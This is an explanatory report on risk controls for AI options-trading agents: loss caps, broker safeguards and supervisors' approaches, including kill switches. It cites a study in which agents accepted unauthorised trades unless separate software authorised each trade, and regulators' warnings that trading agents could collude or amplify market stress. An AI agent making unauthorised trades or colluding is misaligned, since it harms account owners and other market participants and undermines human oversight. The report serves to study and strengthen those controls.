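An agent that sells a call without owning the shares risks an unbounded loss, because a share price has no upper limit. Suppose an agent sells one call with a strike of $100 and collects $200. If the share rises to $300, the agent loses $19,800. A rule that allows only one contract per order would permit this trade. Four of the 13 systems that can reach an unbounded loss had such a limit, which restricts the size of an order but not the loss.

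Human approval does not limit the loss. Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order their AI tools prepare, but an approved order can still expose the customer to unlimited losses if the account permits uncovered sales. The customer may see only a routine order that brings in cash.

The best-protected systems were among the least popular. Two open-source projects each enforced eight of the 18 safeguards, but on GitHub, where developers share code, one had no stars and the other had three. No broker's interface enforced more than three safeguards. Agents could incur unlimited losses through six of the eight brokers' interfaces, and Wang and Saxena argue that those brokers could prevent this by barring agents from uncovered sales, without changing any agent's code.

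The counts do not estimate how common each weakness is among all options agents, because Wang and Saxena chose nine of the open-source projects for their variety. Among the other 17 systems, 11 could reach an unbounded loss. One person scored part of the sample and a language model helped score the rest, but the study did not measure how often two scorers would agree. It covers documented designs, so a system in use may have more or fewer safeguards. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money.

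### Why a loss cap works, and where it fails

A *loss cap* limits how much an agent can lose, whatever the cause. The simplest version is a separate account holding a fixed sum. The agent may use it only to buy assets it pays for in full, and may not borrow or sign contracts that could require more money later. If an owner with $1 million puts $50,000 in the account, trades in it can lose at most 5% of the owner's money, even if a vault is empty, a contract is void or something happens that nobody had considered.

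The cap reduces the profit on sound trades. At an estimated failure probability of 0.5%, Kelly's formula allowed a stake of $495,000 in a trade like the gold one. With a $50,000 cap, a 1% gain earns $500 instead of $4,950. But if the estimate is badly wrong, the owner loses 5% of the capital instead of 49.5%.

A cap based on a calculated maximum loss is weaker, because the calculation can leave out the same risk as the agent's model. Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers calculate the worst loss at expiry and reject orders whose loss exceeds a limit. The Robinhood customer's box spread would have passed, because its worst loss at expiry was close to zero. Wang and Saxena also recommend calculating the loss on each leg alone, which would have flagged the box because one leg was a sold call. But many ordinary protected trades also contain a sold call, so a broker that applied this test strictly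 would reject those too.

Even the separate account does not cap losses if the contracts in it can create debts. Syed Shah had $77,000 in his account and ended the day owing $9 million. An owner who wants a firm limit on losses must keep such contracts out of the account or get the broker to agree to bear any loss beyond the balance.

Trades that each stay within their limit can also add up to a large exposure. If an agent puts 5% of its capital into each of ten trades that rely on the same vault, it loses half its capital if the vault fails. The owner therefore needs a cap on the total exposure to each vault, exchange or legal assumption. That total should count hedged positions in full, unlike UBS's main risk reports, which left out its super seniors because the bank considered them hedged.

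A cap doesn't make a bad strategy good either. An owner who tops the account up to 5% of their remaining capital every month, and loses it every time, will have lost 46% of their original capital after a year. A person who has seen why the last trade failed should therefore have to approve each top-up. The cap also doesn't cover fines for an unlawful trade or claims from others harmed by it.

The software that enforces the cap must not depend on the agent. Gong, Samawi and Medda's *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) tested agents on 36 unauthorised trades. An agent with no rules accepted all 36, and one with the rules in its instructions accepted 20. When separate software had to authorise each trade, none of the unauthorised trades went through, but all eight legitimate ones did. The software also needs its own data. Interactive Brokers' automatic liquidation failed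 on the day the oil price went negative because it used the same faulty prices as the customers' screens.

### What supervisors require

Banking supervisors have long had rules for *model risk*, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 standard on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2 and Bulletin 2026-13, respectively. According to Ren and colleagues, both documents exclude generative and agentic AI, which they describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The new guidance would presumably still cover a bank's options-pricing model, but not an AI agent that trades on the model's output.

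US brokers with direct access to markets must still apply pre-trade controls, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, expects firms to test and monitor agents and to have people oversee them. For US banks, Ren and colleagues conclude that oversight of agents has to come from broader risk rules.

Canada has taken the opposite approach. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly covers AI. Institutions must give each model a risk rating, which determines how often and how thoroughly they review it. An agent's rating can quickly become outdated, because a research agent becomes a trading agent as soon as it gains access to an order tool. Ren and colleagues suggest basing the rating on what the agent does, including the tools it uses, the size of its orders and how often people override it.

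British model-risk principles apply to AI models that inform a bank's business decisions. European rules require investment firms to be able to shut down their trading algorithms. None of the texts in the survey specifies what records an agent must keep or how an examiner should test the agent's explanation of a decision. A supervisor could begin by giving several firms' agents the same trades with planted faults to see whether they all miss the same ones.

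The Bank of England is mainly concerned about many agents acting at once. In April 2026 it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is using simulated markets to study whether agents would make the same trades under stress. In her June speech, Breeden said that relying on a person to oversee every action by an agent was unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

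Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, went further in September, calling for an AI kill switch before formal rules arrive (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

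The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. Business Quarter reported that the committee also saw unresolved questions about who is liable, and who compensates customers, when an automated transaction goes wrong. Firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Several of the survey's ten signals would help answer those questions.

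A market-wide kill switch could stop agents from adding to a collapse, but it would not remove the positions they already held. Margin calls would still fall due, and holders of options might still be able to exercise them. A halt could also come between the two legs of a trade, leaving an agent with unhedged shares. An agent's model should therefore include a trading halt as a possible outcome, and its owner should decide in advance whether stopping the agent means only cancelling its orders or also selling what it holds.
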